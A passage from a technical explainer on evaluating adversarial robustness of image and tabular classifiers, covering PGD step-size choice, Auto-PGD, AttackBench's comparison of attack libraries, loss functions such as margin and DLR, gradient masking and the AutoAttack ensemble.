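T·α ≥ 2ε, starting from any random point.

A run that starts from the original image can change each pixel by at most T·α, where T is the number of iterations and α is the step size. The reach condition requires T·α to be at least ε. When it fails, the real budget is T·α, whatever ε the evaluator reports. This weakens the attack considerably, because for a nearly linear loss the best points are corners of the ε-box, which the run cannot reach.

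A run that meets the condition may still not reach the best corner. A step in the wrong direction can set a pixel back by twice the step length, because the pixel also has to return. If k of the T steps go the wrong way, the pixel may end up only (T − 2k)·α from its start, so an attack needs to exceed the condition by some margin.

In one experiment, Mądry and colleagues ran attacks at many different budgets ε, taking 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100 so that a run could reach the boundary from any starting point and still move along it. The steps add up to 2.5ε. A pixel that has to cross the whole box, a distance of 2ε, can still get there if about one step in ten goes the wrong way, and a pixel that starts in the centre can still reach the boundary if three in ten do.

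Their better-known settings have less slack. For training on CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2 levels with a budget of 8. Those steps cover at most 14 levels, while a random start can require 16. The shortfall is small, since only pixels that start in the lowest eighth of their range cannot reach the top, and they miss it by at most 2 levels. Twenty steps cover up to 40 levels, which is enough from any start.

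"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" uses 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Each pixel can move at most 0.4, which is enough from the original image, but a random start can require a move of 0.6. A third of the possible starting values are too far from the limit the attack is moving toward. This doesn't affect most of an MNIST image, which is black background. A black pixel can't go below 0, so its allowed range is only 0.3 wide and 40 steps can cross it. The grey pixels at the edges of the strokes may not reach their limit.

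*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) set the step size directly from the condition. It used 40 steps of ε/40 without a random start and 40 steps of 2ε/40 with one, so that every pixel could reach every possible value. Both settings meet the condition exactly, so with the random start a single wrong step can leave a pixel ε/10 short of the far face.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that with some standard step sizes the perturbation never reached the boundary, so the effective budget was well below ε. To choose a larger step, the paper models the perturbation as a random walk. If each step moves a pixel up or down by α at random, its typical distance after T steps is α·√T instead of α·T, so reaching ε takes a step of about ε/√T. With 100 steps that is ε/10, four times the step given by the 2.5ε/T rule.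 The random walk is a pessimistic model because the steps of a gradient attack usually agree in direction to some extent, while the 2.5ε/T rule is optimistic.

### A case where PGD looked weaker than FGSM

The reach condition explains an odd result in work by Rajhans and Khawarev. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), they attacked small neural networks that classify phishing web addresses and network intrusions from tables of features. They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and tested ten evenly spaced budgets from 0 to 0.30. Their robustness index is the accuracy averaged over those budgets, so a lower index means a stronger attack. In earlier work, they had found that PGD with ten steps of 0.01 was weaker than single-step FGSM on both datasets. Reviewers found this counterintuitive because PGD is meant to refine FGSM.

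They then varied the step size and kept the number of steps at ten. On the intrusion data, FGSM gave an index of 0.713. The table lists their PGD results with the farthest each setting can move an input, both as a distance and as a multiple of the budget, assuming that runs start from the original input.

| Step size | Travel in ten steps | Non-zero budgets within reach | Robustness index under PGD |
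|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 of 9 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 of 9 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 of 9 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | 0.674 |

PGD beats FGSM only when its step size is large enough to use the whole of every budget. FGSM always uses the full budget, while PGD with a step size of 0.01 gives the same result at a budget of 0.30 as at 0.10. Doubling the step size from 0.05 to 0.10 hardly helps, as expected once PGD can already use the full budget.

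Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, so PGD can use its full budget at the small values of ε but not at the large ones. Rajhans and Khawarev give a different explanation that reverses this. They write that the ten steps add up to ε at the largest budget, but 0.10 is only a third of that budget, 0.30. They also write that at the smallest budget, 0.033, the steps overshoot and clipping keeps the search from ever reaching the boundary. But clipping puts an overshooting value exactly on the boundary.

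They conclude that the effect is specific to rescaled tabular data, but the reach condition does not depend on the type of data. Ten steps of 0.01 would fall just as short on MNIST images with a budget of 0.3. Their advice to set α to ε/T separately for each budget is better than their explanation. This setting meets the condition from the original input, though with no slack, but not from a random start.

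### Why large steps stall

Very large steps avoid the problem of falling short, but they can repeatedly overshoot the point of highest loss. Suppose the budget is 8 levels and the loss is highest when one pixel is 3 levels above its original value. With a step of 16, a run from the original image sends this pixel to +8. The gradient there is negative, so the next step sends it to −8. The pixel then alternates between these two values for the rest of the run, and both give a lower loss than leaving it unchanged.

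With a step of 2, a run that starts at −8 climbs to +2 in five steps, goes on to +4, and then alternates between the two, within a level of the peak but unable to get closer. A step of 0.1 would settle within a tenth of a level, but it would need more than 100 steps to get there from −8. With any fixed step size, moving faster at the start means ending less precisely.

In a real image, many pixels have their best value on a face of the box. A large step does no harm for these pixels, because clipping holds them in place, but it causes problems for pixels whose gradient changes sign as the others move. Once the step is 2ε or more, every pixel with a non-zero gradient lands on a face at every step, so the search covers only the corners of the box.

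Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, and tracked the loss. They tried seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε, with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. The loss levelled off after a few iterations at every step size except the very small ones, and those did not end up with better results. They concluded that the number of iterations is a poor indicator of an attack's strength.

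A flat loss curve shows that more steps of the same size won't help much, but a different step size might. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, which used 20 steps of ε/4, reports that the loss saturated before the last step and takes this as a sign that 20 steps were enough. Mądry and colleagues also observed that the loss levels off quickly. But the loss is also flat when a run cycles around a peak, and in Croce and Hein's experiments other settings reached a higher loss after the fixed-step runs had gone flat. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* also records the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which can help distinguish cycling from convergence. Values near 1 mean that the direction is stable, and negative values mean that the search is oscillating.

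Detecting a cycle can save computation. After its random start, ordinary PGD on a network with no randomness is deterministic, and each image depends only on the one before it. If a run returns to an image it has already visited, it repeats the same steps from then on, as in the two-pixel example that alternated between (100, 3) and (103, 6). *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses this behaviour of fixed steps to end many runs early with no loss of attack strength. The saving matters because, according to the paper, a strong PGD attack may need a limit of thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately.

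*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) compared fixed steps of ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/75 over 150 iterations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, keeping the best of ten random starts for each step size. Under the max norm, ε/10 was best on average. Even the smallest step can travel 2ε in 150 iterations, so every setting met the reach condition, and a step of ε/10 can travel 15ε, far more than the condition requires. The best step size also depended on the norm: ε/4 did well under a Euclidean limit and ε/2 under a limit on the sum of the absolute changes.

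### More steps or more restarts

Mądry and colleagues reported the accuracy of their adversarially trained networks under several combinations of steps and restarts. The column of gradient computations gives the number of steps multiplied by the number of runs.

| Network | Steps | Runs per image | Gradients per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
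| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 45.8% |

Increasing the attack from 7 to 20 steps lowers the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.2 points. Part of this drop may come from the reach condition, which seven steps narrowly fail to meet, but the longer run also has more chances to correct its direction, and these two results aren't enough to separate the effects. On MNIST, 60 additional steps lower accuracy by 1.4 points, while 19 additional runs of 40 steps lower it by 2.8 points but take more than twelve times as much extra computation. Using both changes lowers accuracy by 3.9 points, close to the sum of their separate effects.

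Restarts help when only some starting points lead to a success. If one run in 20 fools the network on a given image, at least one of 20 runs will succeed about 64 percent of the time. Restarts do not help when every run fails because the steps are too short to reach the right region or the gradient gives no useful direction. They matter less in training because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up, so Mądry and colleagues did not use them there.

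Extra iterations help much more on some networks than on others. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained vision encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers for other systems to use. They kept each encoder fixed, trained a linear classifier on top of it, and compared attacks of 10 and 200 steps, each with five restarts at a step size of ε/4 and five at ε/10. The main experiments used a Euclidean budget.

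ViT-B/16 kept 60.1 percent of its correct answers under the 10-step attack and 8.4 percent under the 200-step attack. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 points between the two attacks, but 17 of the 42 encoders lost at least 20. The 10-step attack had not finished maximizing its objective. Its reach was not the limit, since ten steps of ε/4 travel 2.5ε and the evaluation kept the best result from either step size. Accuracy under the 10-step attack was unrelated to the later drop in accuracy (the rank correlation was −0.006), so comparing these two encoders after 10 steps would have given no warning of it.

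Running 200 steps on everything raised the attack time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours, so Huang and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the record of the short attack that took less compute. They first compute how much the margin, here the correct class's lead over its nearest competitor, would fall if the network were linear. Under the max norm this predicted fall is ε times the L1 norm of the margin's gradient, the same formula that gives the gain from a sign step. They then measure how much further the 10-step attack lowers the margin than a single step does, and divide that difference by the predicted fall. They call the result drift.

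For example, suppose the linear prediction is a fall of 4, one step achieves 2, and ten steps achieve 3. The drift is (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25. A large drift means that iteration was already strengthening the attack when it stopped, so more steps will probably strengthen it further. Across the 42 encoders, the rank correlation between the median drift and the accuracy lost by increasing to 200 steps was 0.811. It was 0.819 in a separate test under the max norm. If an evaluator can run the long attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the largest drift finds 11 of the 17 fragile ones, while choosing by accuracy under the short attack finds 5.

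Two hundred steps were not always enough. On five of the encoders, the researchers ran 500 steps on images that had survived 200. The longer attack fooled the classifier on 27.9 percent of the survivors for which a single step had fallen far short of its linear prediction and iteration had then made up much of the difference. In every other group, it succeeded on at most 9.9 percent. The network is most nonlinear around the images in the first group, so it makes sense that they need the most steps.

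### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the attacker only has to choose the number of iterations. They criticized ordinary PGD for keeping the step size fixed, running the same way whether it has 20 steps or 1,000, and ignoring whether the loss is still rising. Auto-PGD begins with very large steps to explore the allowed perturbations and shrinks them when progress stalls.

1. It sets the step size η to 2ε and takes an ordinary signed step from the starting point. This one step can cross the whole box, so the reach condition holds at once.
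2. For every later step it first computes an ordinary PGD step, z = Clip(x + η · sign(g)). It then moves to Clip( x + 0.75(z − x) + 0.25(x − x_prev) ), where x_prev is the point before x. The last term is the momentum.
3. Throughout the run it remembers the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At certain checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size. It does so if fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not improved since then.
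5. Whenever it halves the step size, it goes back to the best point it has found and continues from there.

Momentum already reduces the jumping between faces. If the first step moves the pixel whose best value is +3 from 0 to +8, the gradient then points down, and an ordinary step of 16 would send the pixel to −8. With momentum it moves to 8 + 0.75 × (−16) + 0.25 × 8 = −2, which is inside the box, not on the opposite face.

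The first halving condition detects a run that overshoots, with too many steps that lower the loss. The second detects cycles that the first can miss, such as a run that raises the loss on three steps out of four, drops back on the fourth and repeats the loop without ever exceeding its previous best loss. Going back to the best point so far makes sense because small steps can only search nearby, and that point is the best place to search closely.

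The checkpoints come at fixed fractions of the run, starting at 22 percent. Each interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the last, with a minimum of 6. In a run of 100 steps, they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the attack halves the step size at every checkpoint, a budget of 8 levels gives steps of 16 levels at the start, 2 levels after step 57 and a sixteenth of a level at the end. The last few steps are finer than an 8-bit image can store, so they matter only for an attack that works with unrounded values. Some attacks on image rankers instead keep the step at or above 1/255.

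Because the schedule stretches with the number of iterations, a longer run explores for longer. In Croce and Hein's experiments with up to 1,000 steps, Auto-PGD's loss rose more slowly when it had more iterations but ended higher. It reached a higher loss than every fixed-step run on all four networks, whatever the number of iterations.

The larger comparison covered 43 published models trained to resist max-norm attacks. Croce and Hein ran six variants of PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, and gave every attack 100 iterations and five restarts. They compared Auto-PGD with the best of the six on each model, a demanding test because the fixed-step settings were chosen after the results were known. Auto-PGD still did better on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, on 37 with the margin loss and on 35 with a rescaled margin loss.

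The gain varies a lot. The table gives robust accuracy under cross-entropy for five of the models, using PGD without momentum at the three fixed step sizes.

| Model | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained network, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| PGD-trained network, MNIST | 90.75% | 90.88% | 91.97% | 89.40% |
| Adversarial training "for free", CIFAR-10 | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
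| Feature-scattering defence, CIFAR-10 | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Restricted-hidden-space defence, CIFAR-10 | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |

On Mądry's PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, step sizes of ε/10 and ε/4 give accuracies only a tenth of a point apart, and Auto-PGD lowers accuracy about a quarter of a point further than the better of the two. Over all 43 models, accuracy averaged 54.00 percent under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, against 54.84 percent under the best single fixed-step variant. On well-behaved models, then, an attacker who tunes the step size loses little by using ordinary PGD, and the advantage of Auto-PGD is that it needs no such tuning.

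The step of 2ε does best in the last two rows, though it is poor elsewhere. Croce and Hein say that Auto-PGD loses mostly on models of this kind, and suspect that these defences make the loss surface unsuitable for gradient search. PGD with a step of 2ε then works as an informed random search, moving from corner to corner with only a loose connection to the gradient. An evaluator should therefore suspect gradient masking if very large steps do much better than moderate ones. All the attacks in the fourth row greatly overestimated that defence's robust accuracy, which the full AutoAttack ensemble brought down to 36.64 percent.

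The same paper measures how much restarts add to Auto-PGD. With cross-entropy loss, a single run of 100 steps reduced the robust accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network to 90.57 percent, and five runs reduced it to 89.40 percent. On the CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 44.75 and 44.56 percent. The extra runs lowered accuracy about six times as much on MNIST, which is a good reason not to carry attack settings over from one dataset to another.

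### AttackBench and the differences between libraries

Croce and Hein were testing an attack they had proposed themselves. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison under equal conditions. They collected 102 implementations of about 20 attacks from six public code libraries and the original researchers' own code, and allowed each one at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. They report 815 experiments on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models, but the paper's breakdown, 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, adds up to 650.

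Their score, optimality, covers every budget at once. For each attack they plot robust accuracy against ε and measure the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. They also build a reference curve by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. With ρ for the accuracy on unchanged images and ε₀ for the budget at which the reference curve gets to zero, the score is

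optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ·ε₀ − area for the reference).

If ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10 levels, ρ·ε₀ is 9. An attack with an area of 3.6 against a reference area of 3 then scores (9 − 3.6)/(9 − 3), or 90 percent. A score of 100 percent means the attack found the smallest known change on every image. Because the reference comes from the attacks in the collection, the score measures distance from the best known result, which may not be the true optimum.

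PGD works at one fixed perturbation budget, so the benchmark runs it repeatedly. The search starts at 1/255, doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success, and then narrows the range to find the smallest budget that works. With ten trials, each one gets about 100 steps.

Under the max norm on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored highest, at 97.6 percent when it ran against several target classes in turn and 97.5 percent without targets. The basic iterative method scored 94.6 percent, and single-step FGSM scored 62.9 percent. On ImageNet, the targeted version of Auto-PGD again scored highest, at 99.2 percent, and the basic iterative method scored 98 percent.

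Cinà and colleagues note that none of the first-place attacks under the four norms they tested used a fixed step size, and they take this as confirmation that shrinking the step during the run helps. This is consistent with the Auto-PGD results, but the winning attacks also differ from plain PGD in their losses and targets, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the step size. The basic iterative method, which uses a fixed step, finished only about 3 points behind the winner on CIFAR-10 and about 1 point behind on ImageNet.

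Differences between versions of the same attack were often larger. The table shows the optimality of max-norm PGD on three of the CIFAR-10 models, using five libraries' implementations with their default settings.

| Library | Certified defence | Training meant to cover unseen attacks | Defence that obscures gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 94.2% | 97.3% | 81.9% |
| Foolbox | 93.4% | 96.5% | 76.0% |
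| DeepRobust | 94.7% | 85.4% | 81.7% |
| ART | 95.0% | 85.3% | 86.6% |
| TorchAttacks | 94.5% | 85.1% | 80.9% |

On the second model, the libraries fall into two groups about 11 points apart. ART is near the bottom on that model but at the top on the other two, so no set of defaults is best on all three. Reporting only "we used PGD" omits details that can change an evaluation's result by several points.

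Auto-PGD is supposed to need no settings, yet its implementations differed even more. On ImageNet, the AdvLib version scored 97 percent under the max norm and the original code scored 39.1 percent. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original code uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses the rescaled margin loss. The original code did very well on CIFAR-10 with its default loss, so the choice of loss may not fully explain the gap.

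Another gap came from restarts. Under a limit on the sum of the changes, the Auto-PGD in ART scored about 26 percent on CIFAR-10, against 90.9 percent for the original. ART's version makes five random starts by default, while the original makes one. More restarts normally make an attack stronger, but with a cap on the total number of passes, the extra starts used up the allowance before the search could reach smaller perturbation budgets.

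In AttackBench's tests, the TorchAttacks version of Auto-PGD used one forward pass and no backward pass on batches of 128 images for all three models in the table, so it never computed a gradient. Given one image at a time, it performed as well as the original code. AttackBench also keeps the best adversarial example found during a run, whereas many libraries return the last one. When a fixed-step attack jumps back and forth across a peak, the last point can easily be worse than an earlier one, so an evaluator who uses these libraries directly may get weaker results than the benchmark reports.

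## Classifiers whose loss gives no useful gradient

A better step size does not help PGD when the loss gives no useful gradient. Croce and Hein ran six versions of fixed-step PGD with the cross-entropy loss on a CIFAR-10 network trained by Atzmon and colleagues. All six left robust accuracy at 78.94 percent, as did Auto-PGD. The network classified 81.30 percent of the unaltered images correctly, so the attacks fooled it on only about 2 images in 100. With a different loss and the same budget, Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy to about 40 percent.

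### Small, zero and misleading gradients

A small gradient does not shrink a signed step. If the three-pixel gradient (0.5, −0.1, 0.02) shrinks by a factor of a trillion, its signs are still (+, −, +) and the step is still α · (1, −1, 1). A raw-gradient step would shrink by the same factor and need a step size a trillion times larger to compensate.

When a gradient entry is exactly zero, software returns sign(0) = 0, so the pixel doesn't move. If every entry is zero, the image stays at its random starting point however many steps the attacker takes. The run then tests the network only against random noise, which rarely fools it, and each restart just draws new noise.

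A misleading gradient sends the search in the wrong direction, and a signed step still moves its full length. The gradient may be correct at the current image but wrong a short distance away, as when FGSM in the two-pixel example moved to a corner with a lower loss. It may also be the correct gradient of a loss that doesn't track whether the label flips. Rounding errors can make the computed gradient itself incorrect.

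### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

Write z₁, z₂, … for the logits, the raw class scores. The network's probability for class i is pᵢ, which is e to the power zᵢ divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. For an image of class y, the cross-entropy loss is

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log( Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) ).

Its derivative is p_y − 1 with respect to the true class's logit and pᵢ with respect to each wrong class's logit. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

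∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ, summing over the wrong classes i.

The probabilities add up to 1, so the weights pᵢ of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y. Every weight in the formula is therefore close to zero when the network is almost certain of the true class. If the true class leads a single rival by m logits, both weights are about e⁻ᵐ in size.

In exact arithmetic this would only make the gradient small, and signed steps would still work. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, a 32-bit format that rounds positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero and numbers within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ below 1 to exactly 1. The table shows the two-class case.

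| Lead of the true class | Exact size of both weights | Computed weight on the true class | Computed weight on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

At a lead of 10, the gradient is small but has the right signs. At 20, the computer rounds p_y to 1 and the term for the true class disappears. PGD then follows only the gradient that raises the rival's logit. It could take a step that raises the rival's logit by 1 and the true class's by 3, which makes the network more confident in the right answer. At 110, both weights are zero and PGD stops. The backward pass multiplies these weights by further small numbers, so zeros can appear at smaller leads too. Croce and Hein note that one fast training method uses half precision, a 16-bit format. In that format, the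 rival's weight becomes zero at a lead of about 17.

### Dividing the logits by a constant

Croce and Hein tested this explanation on the network from Atzmon and colleagues. They divided all its logits by a constant (1, 10, 100 or 1,000) and attacked each version with 100 steps of cross-entropy PGD on 1,000 test images. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so all four versions classify every image identically and have the same adversarial examples.

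With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. This is because dividing the logits by 10 reduces a lead of 110 to 11, which raises the rival's weight from 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, a value single precision can store.

Conversely, a developer could multiply a fragile network's logits by a large constant, and its measured robust accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy would be high although no decision had changed. This can also happen by accident if training produces very large logits. An attacker could try rescaling the logits by several constants, but this adds a setting to tune, so Croce and Hein looked for a loss that doesn't depend on the logits' scale.

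### The margin loss and the difference-of-logits-ratio loss

The margin loss, often called the CW loss after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is

margin = (highest wrong logit) − z_y.

The margin loss is the largest incorrect logit minus the correct logit. Its gradient always gives these two logits weights of 1 and −1, so the weights don't vanish as the network becomes more confident.

The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

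DLR = (highest wrong logit − z_y) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

The table shows what happens to each loss when the true class has a logit of 10 and the others have 8, 5 and 1.

| Loss | Original logits | 100 added to every logit | Every logit divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.04 |
| Margin | −2 | −2 | −0.2 |
| DLR | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Adding a constant to every logit leaves all three losses unchanged, but only DLR is also unchanged when the logits are rescaled. Neither change affects the network's decision. For signed steps, the margin loss's dependence on scale is mostly a theoretical weakness, because rescaling changes the size of its gradient but not the signs. Croce and Hein warn only that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide the gradient.

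The denominator also makes the search favour changes that flip the decision. While the network classifies the input correctly, DLR lies between −1 and 0, and it rises fastest towards points where the runner-up catches up with the true class and the third class stays behind.

A targeted attack needs a different denominator. If the target is the third-highest class, the original formula divides the gap between the true class and the target by itself. The loss then stays at −1 however the attacker changes the image, so its gradient is zero. Croce and Hein avoid this by replacing the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. In the example, the targeted loss for the class with logit 5 is −5/(10 − 3), or about −0.71, and the attacker can now increase it by changing the image.

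The margin loss can also give misleading gradients. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) studied targeted attacks, where the loss compares the target's logit with the highest of the others. In one run targeting class 7, classes 8 and 9 alternated as the class with the highest logit. Each step lowered whichever was highest and let the other rise, so class 7 never became the highest. Against one defence, 226 of 512 CIFAR-10 images had some budget at which the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times.

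The proposed remedy is a loss that adds up the amounts by which the other logits exceed the target's. If the target has a logit of 4 and two other classes have 5 and 4.9, minimizing the margin loss pushes down only the 5, while minimizing the sum, 1 + 0.9, pushes down both. With this loss, Auto-PGD found on average 0.5 to 12.3 percent more adversarial examples than with the earlier losses, depending on the dataset and model.

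### How much the loss changes the average

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on the 43 models they had used to compare step rules. The table gives average robust accuracy for Auto-PGD and for the best fixed-step version of PGD, which used momentum and a step of ε/4.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-step PGD | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

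Changing the loss from cross-entropy lowered the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while changing the step rule lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. An attacker with time to change only one should usually change the loss.

Under Auto-PGD, three of the 43 networks produce about three quarters of the average gain from switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss. One is the network from Atzmon and colleagues. Another, trained with a replacement for cross-entropy, kept 85.58 percent accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy and almost none when it used the margin loss. On Mądry's PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, cross-entropy was slightly the strongest of the three attack losses, leaving 44.56 percent accuracy, against about 45.6 for the margin loss and 46.0 for DLR.

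DLR is the safer of the two newer losses. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Cross-entropy is also useful against networks with random components, though the averages don't show this. An input that only just flips the label may be classified correctly on the next random draw, and cross-entropy keeps lowering the network's confidence in the true class after the flip.

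### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can come from training, from the network's design, or from a deliberate attempt to stop attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term obfuscated gradients for masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable. It describes three kinds and a way to get around each.

| Kind | Typical cause | What the attacker does |
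|---|---|---|
| Shattered | An operation with no usable slope, such as rounding the pixels | Replaces the operation with a smooth one in the backward pass only |
| Stochastic | Random changes to the input or the network | Averages the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | A long computation, such as an optimisation loop inside the defence | Rewrites the problem in variables that bypass the loop |

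The simplest case is a function that rounds pixels to a few levels. It is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD stops. But its output is close to its input, so the attacker can treat it as the identity function, whose slope is 1, in the backward pass. The forward pass must still use the real rounding. When Athalye and colleagues used a smooth substitute in both passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely.

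They applied these methods to nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks reduced six of these to between 0 and 9 percent accuracy and partly broke the seventh, which kept 55 percent. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47 percent.

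Training can also mask gradients by accident. This is probably why PGD overstated the Euclidean robustness of the box-trained MNIST network, whose first layer, as Mądry and colleagues found, had learned to threshold the pixels. If a filter outputs zero for any pixel below 0.3, its slope at a black pixel is exactly zero, and a max-norm attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot push that pixel past the threshold. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 4.5 can turn 20 black pixels completely white, since √20 is about 4.47, but the gradient at a black pixel does not indicate that this would help.

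The decision boundary attack was the gradient-free attack that succeeded on this network. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. It uses only the network's decisions, so flat regions of the loss don't stop it. Even under this attack, the network was more robust to changes measured by Euclidean distance than an ordinarily trained network.

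FGSM training can also mask gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that training on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255 is extremely unstable and sometimes leads to "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network relies on masked gradients. This is consistent with PGD's complete success against Mądry's FGSM-trained network.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

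- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

None of these signs proves that a model masks its gradients. Two of them appeared in Rajhans and Khawarev's experiments on tabular data, where FGSM beat PGD and PGD got no stronger above a certain budget, but steps that were too short explain both. Masking can also occur without the signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise and concluded that some cases of obfuscation don't show the five signs on the checklist.

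### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to guess which kind of failure to expect. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any succeeds.

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy runs once for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss runs for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, also aims at nine classes. It approximates the boundary between the true class and the target by a flat surface and looks for the smallest change that crosses it.
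4. Square Attack, the random search over square patches, gets 5,000 tries per image.

Square Attack computes no gradient, so it can still work when the gradient is zero or misleading. It is usually weaker than the other three attacks when the gradient is good. The table shows the robust accuracy of five of the networks under each attack and the figure each network's developers reported.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
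|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Replacement training loss, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| PGD-trained, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

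The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps as the pixels change. FAB found no adversarial examples on it, and Square Attack did best. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many tries and ten restarts, robust accuracy fell to 8.0 percent on a sample of 500 images. Even AutoAttack's estimate of 18.50 percent was therefore too high.

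Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 models without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 of them and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original paper's, which had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

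Targeted DLR was the most consistent of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model, while cross-entropy was as much as 89 points behind, Square Attack 70 and FAB 59. Some later researchers leave FAB out. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) does so because FAB was much less effective on the models it evaluates. Omitting FAB saves computation on networks with good gradients, but it removes some of the variety that protects against one attack failing unexpectedly.

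### RobustBench and the limits of a standard test

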